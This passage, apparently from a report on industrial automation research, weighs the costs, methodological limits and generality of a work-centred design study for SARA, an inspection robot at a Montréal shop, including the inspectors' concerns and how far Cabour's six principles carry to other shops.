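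None of the accounts gives the cost in money, so the return can't be calculated. Inspectors, who are outside the project, also have to give up working time and describe their habits to a team that may be automating their jobs. In Montréal, they worried less once they saw their work compared with the machine's limited abilities and learned that the project covered only three kinds of part. The engineers were also concerned about a researcher interfering with their part of the project.

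The methods probably looked weaker in this case than they could be, for two reasons. First, the fieldwork began after the partners had chosen the technology and partly built it, so it could change what SARA was for but not the choice of a robot in an enclosed cell. Work-centred design would have started with whether that was the right tool. Second, inspectors checked the descriptions of their work but never joined the design meetings, so engineers and researchers rated the 120 functions and settled the eight cases without them.

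The last objection is that SARA is a single case. Reviewers for an academic journal told the researchers in 2022 that the lessons of the coverage study were not general enough for others to use. Cabour's thesis responds with six principles, such as studying the workers and the engineers at the same time, but they come from the same project and nobody has tested them on another. Inspectors at a second shop could go through the 120 functions in a few meetings, cross out those that do not apply and add any that are missing. If they changed little, other shops could reuse the list and save much of the cost of the first study. If they changed a great deal, each shop would need its own fieldwork, because Montréal's list would not match its inspectors' work.
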